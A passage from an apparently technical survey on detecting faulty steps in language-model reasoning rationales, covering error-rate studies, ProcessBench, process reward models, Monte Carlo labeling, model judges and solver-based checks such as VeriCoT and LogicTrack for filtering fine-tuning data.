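Logic puzzles allow a more direct comparison between models, because software can compute the correct intermediate values. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same puzzles, which consist of rules such as "b is true if c is not true". The prompt specified how to interpret "not". A program then searched each response for the truth values assigned to two key propositions and compared them with the certified values.

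| Model | Right answers | With a checkable statement | Contradicting a certified value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 480 | 219 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 480 | 262 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 455 | 243 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 314 | 150 | 21 (14.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 224 | 105 | 24 (22.9%) |
| Llama3-8B | 224 | 71 | 28 (39.4%) |

The percentages cover only responses in which the program found a checkable statement, so they leave out more than half of the weaker models' right answers. The program checks only two propositions, using fixed text patterns, and could miss an error elsewhere in a response. The zeros for the three frontier models therefore do not mean that all their reasoning was sound.

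On some puzzles, weaker models can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose that b is true if c is not, c is true if d is not, and d is true if b is not. No assignment of truth values satisfies all three rules. Under one of the study's conventions, a statement is true if it holds in every consistent assignment, so the statement in question is true by default because there are none. A model that overlooks the loop and follows the rules forward reaches the same answer.

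Llama3-8B answered 25 of 30 puzzles of this kind correctly, but none of its responses gave the reason. Qwen2.5-coder answered 23 correctly and gave the reason once. Bao and colleagues then reused the 30 puzzles with a different convention, under which a statement must hold in at least one consistent assignment. This changed the correct answer to "no", and the two models were right only 2 and 3 times.

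Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every puzzle, so this test was easy for them. The frontier models in the physics study were right 65 percent of the time, and errors turned up in the reasoning behind 15.6 percent of their right answers. The subjects and definitions differ, but the two results fit the idea that the rate of faulty rationales depends on how hard the problems are for the particular model. A stronger teacher can produce cleaner rationales for the same problems, but some of that gain may disappear if the developer also moves on to harder ones.

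### Counting errors in long rationales

The solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected had between five and nine steps on average. A current reasoning model may write over a hundred, including false starts, checks and corrections, so it has many more chances to make an error and to detect one.

If each step had the same independent probability e of being faulty, the share of rationales with at least one faulty step would be

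$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

where n is the number of steps. With e = 1 percent, this gives about 8 percent for a rationale of 8 steps and 79 percent for one of 154 steps. The step error rate is the same in both cases, so a comparison of short and long rationales needs both counts.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined rationales from a recent model, Nemotron 3 Super. The model solved each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times, producing 1,920 rationales that averaged 154 steps. Four other language models then searched the rationales for defects, and a moderator combined their findings. They rated each defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal.

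| | Right-answer rationales | Wrong-answer rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rationales | 1,536 | 384 |
| Defects per rationale | 0.99 | 4.86 |
| Fatal defects per rationale | 0.17 | 2.31 |
| With at least one defect above neutral | 505 (32.9%) | 372 (96.9%) |

Two thirds of the right-answer rationales had no defect above neutral, and the others had about three each, which gives the average of 0.99. At most 17 percent of right-answer rationales had a fatal defect, because the average was 0.17 per rationale, and the share is lower if some had several.

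The defects also tended to occur together in the same rationales. The models flagged 8,711 of 295,453 steps, or 2.9 percent. If these steps had been scattered independently, about 99 percent of the rationales would have contained at least one, but only 46 percent contained a defect above neutral. In one common type of defect, the model that wrote the rationale adopts a false premise and reasons from it for many steps without correcting it, which helps explain the clustering.

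These figures come from language models' judgments, and *Reasoning Jury* warns against taking individual findings at face value. In a separate test against human labels, a panel of nearly the same models missed about a quarter of the faulty steps, and about a fifth of the steps it flagged were sound. The contrast between right and wrong answers is still informative, because rationales with wrong answers had about 14 times as many fatal defects as those with right answers.

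### Errors that the final answer does not use

A long rationale can contain a false step that does not affect its answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, tried to separate such errors from those that do. They used language models to divide rationales into small steps and identify which earlier steps each one depends on. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether a step was valid. They could then follow the links forward from an invalid step to see whether the final answer depended on it.

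The main results cover three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b, on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test in the natural sciences. Averaged over the models and tests, 79.6 percent of the errors had no link to a final answer, 6.0 percent contributed to a right one, and 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. The split was similar on AIME alone, where 329 of 399 errors had no link to a final answer, 22 contributed to a right one, and 48 led to a wrong one.

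An unused error does not always lie on an abandoned path. Lee and colleagues checked 30 unused errors by hand and found several explanations:

| What happened to the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model tried a different strategy | 12 |
| The model checked the step and corrected it | 10 |
| The model rejected the assumption behind it | 3 |
| The step was irrelevant to the solution | 2 |
| The automatic analysis had missed a link | 3 |

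Among steps that a model later explicitly corrected, the judge considered 64 percent of the originals and 84 percent of the replacements valid. So the models repaired many errors, but they also replaced steps that had been right.

The automatic judge made mistakes too. When Lee and colleagues inspected 153 flagged errors, they considered 94 to be clear errors, 29 to be errors to some extent, and 30 not to be errors. They also reanalyzed DeepSeek-R1's AIME solutions with GPT-5.1 identifying the steps and links. The share of unused errors hardly changed, from 89.3 to 89.7 percent, but the share that contributed to a right answer rose from 3.7 to 9.2 percent, and the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0 to 1.1 percent. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore more reliable than the split among the rest.

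The pattern differs in models that do not produce long reasoning by default. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, only 34 percent of the errors on AIME were unused, and 63 percent led to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception on AIME, where 90 percent of its errors were unused, but on GPQA-Diamond 29 percent were.

These results are relevant to real training data because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were the teacher models for OpenMathReasoning. The judge flagged 215 errors in DeepSeek-R1's 30 AIME solutions, or about seven per solution, and 123 in QwQ-32B's, or about four per solution. These counts include solutions with wrong answers, which the dataset's filter would remove. The results suggest that many rationales in such a dataset contain false steps, but that the final argument usually does not depend on them.

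### Different rates from the same rationales

The choice of unit and the treatment of repaired errors can change the result more than the choice of model does. The following rates, calculated from the published counts, describe just two sets of rationales:

| Study | What is counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Jury* | Flagged steps among all steps | 2.9% |
| | Rationales with a defect above neutral, among all rationales | 45.7% |
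| | The same, among right-answer rationales | 32.9% |
| | Right-answer rationales with a fatal defect | at most 17% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Rationales with any error, among all rationales | 45.1% |
| | The same, among right-answer rationales | 15.6% |
| | The same, without repaired or exploratory errors | 10.4% |
| | Right answers that rest on a failed argument | 1.3% |

Someone who wants to know whether correct answers came from valid reasoning needs the share of rationales whose arguments fail. A developer preparing SFT data also has to consider other errors, because the loss includes false steps that the teacher later corrects. Training on a false step and its correction may teach the student to notice mistakes, but it also raises the probability that the student makes them.

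If these rates held for OpenMathReasoning's 3.2 million rationales, about 42,000 (1.3 percent) would rest on a failed argument, and more than a million (32.9 percent) would have a defect of any importance. Neither rate comes from a sample of that dataset, whose problems and teachers differ from those in both studies. The comparison shows only how much an audit's result would depend on its definition of a faulty rationale.

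## Finding faulty steps with language models and trained step scorers

Expert annotation costs several dollars per rationale, so developers need software to check the steps in a large dataset. They can prompt a general language model to look for errors (a model judge) or train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step. The best detectors now find most errors in competition mathematics, but they do much worse in logic and science.

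### How a model judge finds the first error

ProcessBench, whose expert labels supplied the error rates above, is also a standard test for detectors. Zheng and colleagues used language models as judges in four steps:

1. They split each solution into steps. Models place paragraph breaks inconsistently, so the team removed all breaks and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model insert new ones without changing the text.
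2. They put the problem and the numbered steps into a prompt.
3. They asked the judge to go through the steps in order, which lets it compare each one with the problem and the steps before it.
4. They had it return the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it found none.

Annotators were asked to mark only the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a step gives x = 2 instead of the correct x = 3, the next step may apply correct algebra to the wrong number, and annotators could reasonably label that next step right or wrong.

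One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ always equals cos(180° − θ), which turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, tested this rule with 30° and found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs. It marked the step that used the false rule as the first error, as the experts had. The correct answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

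### How ProcessBench scores a detector

A detector that calls every solution sound never raises a false alarm, and one that flags everything never misses a faulty solution. ProcessBench therefore combines two accuracies in an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{faulty}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{faulty}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

Here a<sub>faulty</sub> is the share of faulty solutions in which the detector correctly locates the first error, and a<sub>sound</sub> is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, one PRM accepted 95.0 percent of the sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems but located only 4.0 percent of the first errors. Its F1 was 7.7, whereas the ordinary average is 49.5. The overall score is the average F1 on the four test sets. Elsewhere, F1 usually combines precision and recall, so scores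 from other tests may not be comparable.

### Where a PRM gets its labels

A process reward model usually starts as a language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a score at the end of each step. The score depends only on the problem and the steps so far. The first step with a score below a chosen threshold counts as the first error.

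To learn this, the PRM needs many labelled steps. People can supply them, as they did for PRM800K, a 2023 dataset with over 800,000 step labels. Its annotators labelled each step 1, 0 or −1. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) interpret 1 as correct and helpful, 0 as correct but not the best next step, and −1 as wrong. The annotators stopped at the first error, so the dataset contains little information about how solutions recover from mistakes.

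Monte Carlo estimation labels steps without annotators. A model writes N continuations from a step, and software counts how many (K) reach the reference answer. The label can be the share K/N, or "correct" if K is at least 1 and "wrong" if K is 0. Math-Shepherd, a PRM from 2024, popularized this method. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step.

A model judge can also label the steps. To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source:

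| Source of labels | Training examples | First errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The detector trained on human labels performed best, with less than a third of the data. Zhang and colleagues then kept an example only if both automatic methods placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40 percent of the examples, but a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released models, trained on a larger set filtered the same way, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

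### Why Monte Carlo labels are often wrong

Monte Carlo estimation labels a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it, not by whether the step is valid. It can therefore label a false step good if the model notices and corrects the error, or a valid step bad if the model then fails to finish the problem.

Suppose that 10 percent of continuations from a given step reach the right answer. The chance that all eight sampled continuations fail is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so a valid step has a 43 percent chance of being labeled "wrong" and a false step has a 57 percent chance of being labeled "correct". These probabilities depend only on the success rate, so sampling more continuations would make the estimate of that rate more precise but would not distinguish a valid step from a false one with the same rate.

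A false step can get a good label even if no later step fixes it. In the notebook example, the false-positive rationale gets 4 from 2 + 2 instead of 2 × 2. Almost any continuation will add 3 dollars for the pen and reach the correct answer, 7, so Monte Carlo estimation would label the false step as correct.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on PRM800K's test set. The two sets of labels agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Agreement was 63 percent with a general model of 32 billion parameters, lower than with a math model of 1.5 billion. A more capable model fails less often after valid steps, but it may also reach the right answer after more false ones.

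How often a PRM picks right answers is a poor guide to whether it can remove false-positive rationales. When Zhang and colleagues had their PRMs pick the best of eight solutions, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels picked right answers slightly more often (65.9 percent) than the one trained on human labels (64.9 percent), but it was much worse at locating errors. Several other PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions.

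ProcessBench contains 521 rationales that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. According to the published rates, the Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in about 14 percent of them, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues did so in about 66 percent. Outside GSM8K, which has only seven of these cases, the larger PRM located errors in rationales with right answers nearly as often as it located errors in general.

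### Newer ways to train PRMs

Several methods from 2026 try to improve automatic labels or avoid them. Xie and colleagues had a judge read every continuation that reached the right answer. If a later step explicitly corrected the step under test, the continuation counted as a failure. This raised agreement with human labels to 67–71 percent. They then trained a PRM, replaced labels that differed strongly from its predictions, and trained it again. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 with the judge's relabeling, and 57.4 after retraining. The judge's relabeling would not help with the notebook rationale, since no later step corrects its false rule.

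Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor reference answers. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured how probable a language model found these signs. The score for a first error at step j is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. As an illustration, suppose a solution has three steps with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Without the logarithms, the score for an error at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The scores are 0.10 for step 1, 0.054 for step 3 and 0.216 for no error, so step 2 is the most plausible choice.

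Gadetsky and colleagues scored several solutions together, so that earlier ones could serve as examples for later ones, and trained a process reward model (PRM) to choose error positions with high joint scores. This raised the average F1 to about 48, from about 37 when the same language model judged each solution separately. They acknowledge that their PRM may locate errors less accurately than the best PRMs trained with labels, although it selected answers about as well.

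Most PRMs learn only whether the solution has gone wrong yet. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, also model recovery, which matters for long rationales. Their PRM predicts the probability b that a step breaks a valid argument and the probability r that it repairs a broken one. The probability G that the argument is valid after step t is then

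$$G_t = G_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-G_{t-1})\,r_t$$

If G is 0.9 and the next step has b = 0.8 and r = 0, G falls to 0.18. If a correction follows with b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, G rises to 0.91. Because the final probability depends on every step, the PRM can learn from answer labels as well as step labels. Trained on a fifth of PRM800K and additional answer labels, it scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 for step labels alone and 56.2 for answer labels alone. But a high final G doesn't mean every step is valid, so a developer preparing SFT data would also have to check each step's b.

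Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to estimate how far its own score can be trusted. For each step, it predicts a success rate μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the estimate is more certain. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

When the predicted success rate μ is 0.8, a κ of 3 gives 0.8 ± 0.2, and a κ of 63 gives 0.8 ± 0.05. On problems with images, the method improved the choice among 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model, but it hardly changed how well the PRM detected faulty steps. The PRM's labels are still Monte Carlo counts, so its estimate of a step's success rate can have a narrow range even when the step is false.

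### Scores since 2024

The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench. The 2026 scores are from *LSR-Ben*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who let these judges reason at length before answering.

| Detector | Type | Year of result | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 2024 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 2024 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 2025 | 73.5 |
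| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge | 2026 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge | 2026 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Judge | 2026 | 84.4 |

Test conditions differed between the studies, which can change a score by several points, so the results don't show that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, is a better judge than its successors. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts, but 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged three separate runs. The expert labels may also contain mistakes, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and a judge loses credit if it finds a real error that the experts missed.

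Extended reasoning helped every judge that Sun and colleagues tested with and without it. The gain on ProcessBench was largest for small models. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 54.1 to 73.6, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose only from 83.4 to 84.4.

### Errors that detectors still miss

LSR-Ben applies the same test to logic and science. It contains 3,595 solutions by 15 models, and three annotators looked for the first error in each.

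| Detector | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben, average | LSR-Ben, deductive logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 | 50.1 |

Much of the PRM's drop probably comes from its training, which covered only mathematics. The judges had no such restriction, but their scores fell too. Longer solutions may be part of the reason. Solutions in LSR-Ben average almost 14 steps, and those in deductive logic average 21, compared with about seven in ProcessBench.

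PRMs and judges tend to make different mistakes. On the faulty solutions, the 72-billion-parameter PRM missed the first error in 56.7 percent of cases and flagged an earlier, sound step in 16.6 percent. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning missed the first error in 18.1 percent and flagged an earlier, sound step in 41.7 percent. If a developer discards every flagged rationale, a faulty rationale is removed even when the flag is on the wrong step, so GPT-5.5 would have removed at least 81.9 percent of the faulty solutions. The exact position matters if the developer wants to keep the valid steps before the error.

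Detection also depends on the type of error. The four best PRMs missed an average of 67 percent of errors that came from false background knowledge. The four best judges missed a smaller share of these, but they missed 36 percent of calculation errors, their highest miss rate for any type.

Pala and colleagues tried to improve detection by having their PRM first classify errors as mathematical errors or conflicts with the question and earlier steps. On PRMBench, which tests many types of subtle fault, it scored 67.7, against 65.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Detecting contradictions separately was not the source of the benefit, since a version that combined the two error types scored slightly higher on consistency between steps (70.0 against 68.7).

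Errors can be hard to find even with a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts reference solutions because the experts hesitated when unsure of the right approach. The experts still often disagreed about faulty solutions to the hardest problems. A model judge with a reference solution faces similar difficulties, because a sound rationale may use a different method from the reference and a faulty one may contain all the expected numbers, as the notebook rationale does with 4 and 7.

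### What a filter leaves in the dataset

A developer can't tell from an F1 score alone how clean the filtered dataset will be, because that also depends on how many rationales were faulty to begin with. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of faulty rationales and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If it also identified the faulty step correctly each time, its F1 would be 84.7, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The table shows the result of applying this detector to 1,000 rationales and discarding everything it flags.

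| | 5% faulty at the start | 50% faulty at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rationales flagged | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Sound rationales flagged | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 89% |
| Rationales kept | 865 | 550 |
| Faulty share of those kept | 1.2% | 18% |

The filtered set is nearly clean in the first dataset even though most flags are wrong, while almost a fifth of the rationales left in the second are faulty despite mostly correct flags. A developer who inspects only a sample of the flags could therefore misjudge the filtered data, because many false alarms may mean only that there were few errors to find. Sampling the kept rationales would give a better idea of the data's quality.

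The published Omni-MATH rates allow a similar estimate for a real detector. About 52 percent of the benchmark's right-answer solutions have a faulty step. The 72-billion-parameter PRM located 64.5 percent of these errors and accepted 78.8 percent of the sound solutions. At these rates, filtering 1,000 right-answer solutions would leave about 380 sound ones and at most 184 faulty ones, so up to a third of the filtered set would be faulty.

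A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 50 percent faulty rationales, a second filter with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce the faulty share from 18 to about 5 percent, but it would also discard another 45 sound rationales. Two similar models probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Sun and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with judges, since PRMs tend to miss errors and judges tend to flag too much.

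A detector is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer rationale. If it wrongly flagged just 1 percent of sound steps, independently of each other, discarding every rationale with a flagged step would remove most of those with 154 steps.

### Comparing the reasoning with the stated answer

Some methods check only whether the final answer agrees with the reasoning before it. This is easier than checking every step, since it does not require a correct solution. It is useful for rationales that have already passed the answer check, because if the reference answer is right and the reasoning leads to a different one, the reasoning must be faulty. In the rationale about Billy, for example, the reasoning supports an airport, but the final answer is "train station".

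Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, had Claude Opus 4.6 compare reasoning and answers in transcripts of AI safety tests. The prompt told the model not to judge whether the answer was correct. It had to go through a list of possible faults in a fixed order and choose the first that applied:

- The text does not engage with the question.
- The reasoning argues in incompatible directions.
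- It is incoherent.
- It ends with one conclusion, but the answer gives another.
- It raises considerations that the answer ignores.
- It is too thin to have led to such a specific answer.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 transcripts, some edited by hand to introduce a mismatch. Nearly all of its flags were correct (96 percent precision), but it missed more than a quarter of the inconsistencies (71 percent recall). It classified none of the five examples of incompatible reasoning correctly. These examples are the closest to rationales with two conflicting steps, so the scanner may be weak at finding contradictions within an argument. Santano did not test it on mathematics.

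In unedited transcripts from three models, the share of flagged answers ranged from 0 to 26 percent, depending on the model and the test. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked at which stage of its development it would expect to see a piece of software configuration. Its reasoning ended by favouring evaluation, but it answered "pretraining". Gemini provides only a summary of its reasoning, so the summary may have caused some of the apparent mismatches.

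*AutoRubric* (2025) describes a judge for mathematics problems with images that identifies which answer the reasoning supports and compares it with the stated answer. In a manual check of 100 judgments from five test sets, the judge had a precision of over 90 percent and a recall of over 85 percent.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a related test called forward consistency, which checks whether generated reasoning explains a student's wrong answer. Software hides the final answer, a model continues the reasoning, and the software compares the new answer with the hidden one. If the notebook rationale calculates 7 but then answers 8, the model will probably answer 7, which reveals the mismatch. The test can raise a false alarm if the model corrects an earlier mistake and arrives at a different answer. It would not detect the false-positive version of the rationale, whose steps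 lead to the stated answer.

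## Finding faulty steps with calculators, logic solvers and proof checkers

Model judges and PRMs only estimate whether a step is valid. Calculators, logic solvers and proof checkers give exact results, but only for statements in a formal language. Most rationales are in ordinary language, so a language model usually has to translate them first, and a mistake in the translation can let a faulty step pass.

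### Recomputing the arithmetic

The simplest check is to recompute every equation in a rationale. The reference solutions in GSM8K make this easy because they mark each calculation with double angle brackets, which software can find and evaluate. In other rationales, a program can search for text such as "40 − 15 = 25". This takes very little computation and catches errors such as the Qwen solution that gave 3.318 for ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. But it can miss logical errors, the most common type in the sample that Liang and colleagues annotated, because they can occur even when all the arithmetic is correct.

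Consider this invented problem: "A shop has 40 apples in the morning. It sells 15 before noon and 10 after noon. How many are left in the evening?" The correct answer is 15. A model might write:

1. The shop starts with 40 apples and sells 15 before noon, so 40 − 15 = 25 are left at noon.
2. Five of the apples have gone bad, so the shop throws them away.
3. The shop had 30 apples at noon. Without the 5 bad ones and the 10 sold after noon, 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 are left. Answer: 15.

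Both equations and the answer are correct, so the rationale passes both the calculator check and the answer check. But the problem doesn't mention bad apples, and step 3 starts with 30 apples although step 1 found 25, two errors that cancel out. A calculator can confirm that 30 − 5 − 10 equals 15, but it can't check whether these are the right numbers to combine.

### Translating each step into logic

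To find such errors, software has to compare a step with the problem and the earlier steps. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, do this with a language model and Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. If E stands for everything established so far and F for the new step, Z3 can run two tests:

- F contradicts E if E and F cannot both be true.
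- F follows from E if E and "not F" cannot both be true.

VeriCoT goes through the rationale in order and treats each step as follows:

1. The language model translates the step into a formula, and defines new terms if the existing ones are not enough. If several attempts fail, VeriCoT records the step as untranslatable.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts what is established. If so, VeriCoT records a contradiction.
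3. Otherwise, Z3 tests whether the formula follows. If it does, the step passes.
4. If neither is the case, the language model looks for supporting premises in the question, in any source document and in common sense. It drops those that conflict with established statements, and Z3 tests the step again. If the step still does not follow, VeriCoT records it as ungrounded.

A model judge can then check whether the premises are acceptable. Applied to the apple rationale, the procedure should give these results:

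| Step | Formula | Supporting premises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start = 40, sold before noon = 15, noon = 25 | The problem gives the first two numbers, and common sense supplies the rule that the rest is the start minus the sales | Follows |
| 2 | bad = 5 | None, since apples can go bad but nothing shows that five did | Ungrounded |
| 3 | noon = 30, evening = 30 − 5 − 10 | Not needed, since step 1 established noon = 25 | Contradiction |

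Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law, but not on mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote and translated the rationales.

| Test set | Right answers, all rationales | Rationales that passed | Right answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
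| SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

The last column, which Feng and colleagues call precision, shows how often verified rationales have the right answer, not how often their steps are sound. On BioASQ, it is only 3 points higher than for all rationales. Keeping only verified rationales would also discard 44 percent of those with right answers on ProofWriter, 74 percent on BioASQ and 84 percent on SARA.

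Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure, but they don't always damage the argument. In one ProofWriter example, the model correctly works out that a mouse visits a rabbit. It also claims that no animals eat each other apart from those listed, which the puzzle does not state and the argument does not need. A tax-law rationale failed because it mentioned that "there might be jurisdictional implications", a possibility that the logic could not express. When the model could revise its rationales using VeriCoT's error reports, pass rates rose to 60.1 percent on ProofWriter, 33.4 percent on BioASQ and 25.2 percent on SARA.

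### Premises that a model invents

Nearly all rationales that passed relied on premises the language model had supplied. In a version of VeriCoT without model-supplied premises, the pass rates were 3.3 percent on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on BioASQ and 0.6 percent on SARA. Word problems also depend on unstated premises, such as the rule that selling apples reduces the stock.

The model may supply whatever premise would make the step follow. If it added "five apples had gone bad", step 2 of the apple rationale would follow and Z3 would accept it. The model judge should catch this, but its decision is also an estimate. It accepted 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises, depending on the test set. The rate was lowest on SARA, where it rejected about one in six. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, VeriCoT can prove that the translated rationale follows from the premises, but cannot guarantee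 that the premises or the original text are correct.

### Fine-tuning on verified rationales

Feng and colleagues then used VeriCoT to select training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Claude's rationales, once on a random selection and once on rationales that had passed both the solver and the model judge. In a further stage, they used pairs of rationales, one that had passed and one that had failed, to train the Qwen model to prefer the one that had passed.

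| Training | ProofWriter, accuracy | ProofWriter, pass rate | BioASQ, accuracy | BioASQ, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 21.8% | 77.4% | 22.8% |
| Random rationales | 47.3% | 24.6% | 78.5% | 22.9% |
| Verified rationales | 51.1% | 23.2% | 79.7% | 22.9% |
| Verified rationales, then pairs | 51.8% | 27.8% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Students trained on verified rationales were more accurate than those trained on random ones, by 3.8 points on ProofWriter (about 15 of 400 test questions) and 1.2 points on BioASQ (about 4 of 340). The students' own rationales passed more often only after they had also trained on the pairs.

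The gain in accuracy may have little to do with sound steps. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the higher share of right answers among verified rationales, which an ordinary answer check would also have raised. They did not compare verified rationales with ones that had passed an answer check, so the experiment does not show that checking the steps adds anything when reference answers are available. It does suggest that solver checks are useful without reference answers.

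### Linking each step to its premises

A step may depend on only one or two of the steps before it. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) have a language model identify each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. They call the resulting graph a PARC. The model then checks whether each step is consistent with its premises, with the rest of the text left out so that it can't affect the check. This method uses no solver, so the steps don't need to be translated into a formal language, but its results are still a model's judgments.

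The graph also separates new errors from inherited ones. In the notebook rationale, adding 2 notebooks to a price of 2 dollars is a new error. The next step correctly adds the pen but starts from that unsupported result, so it is an accumulation error. The links show a developer which later steps depend on a mistake and which could be kept.

On GSM8K rationales, GPT-4o classified 79.8 percent of steps correctly when it first identified the premises and 68.5 percent when it worked from the full text instead. The improvement was largest for accumulation errors. In GSM8K rationales with wrong answers, Llama-3.1-70B recognized 57.5 percent of these errors with premises and 12 percent without them.

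The drawback was more false alarms. On MATH rationales that reached the right answer, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 77.9 percent. Missed premises probably don't explain much of this drop, since the model found about 97 percent of the premises on that test set. The reference labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and when Mukherjee and colleagues checked 71 by hand, they disagreed with 5 of its error labels. All these models date from 2024. Lee and colleagues have since used similar links to trace errors through the much longer rationales of reasoning models.

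### Checking steps while the model writes

VeriCoT checks a rationale after it is complete, when many steps may already depend on an early error. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, run a similar check during generation. The model must state the facts a step uses, any background knowledge that connects them, and one conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step, Z3 tests it, and the program calculates a score:

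$$\text{score} = \lambda \cdot \text{fidelity} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{verification}$$

The weight λ sets the balance between fidelity and verification in the score. Fidelity is 1 if the stated facts come from the problem or acceptable common sense and don't conflict, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if Z3 refutes it or the translation fails. If Z3 can prove neither the conclusion nor its negation, the step gets partial credit. When the score is below 0.8, the model has to rewrite the step using the error report. After two failed rewrites, the program keeps the best version, so the finished rationale can still contain unverified steps.

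Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight benchmarks in logic, science and law, but none in mathematics. With LogicTrack, the share of problems that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5 to 46.6 percent, and its overall accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.5 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose from 9.2 to 32.8 percent, but accuracy rose only from 55.1 to 56.8 percent. Solver checks both guided the writing of the rationales and measured the results, so part of the gain may come from steps that are easier to translate for the solver rather than sounder. LogicTrack also failed in some cases, such as on SARA, where the share of unverified steps in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rationales rose from 55.0 to 68.4 percent.

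Hu and colleagues also produced about 6,000 training texts from these runs. Many contain a rejected step, a marker for backtracking and then the corrected step. The loss covers the rejected step too. These are averages over the eight benchmarks:

| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unverified steps before | Unverified steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 68.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% |
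| Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 63.1% | 37.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 71.2% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

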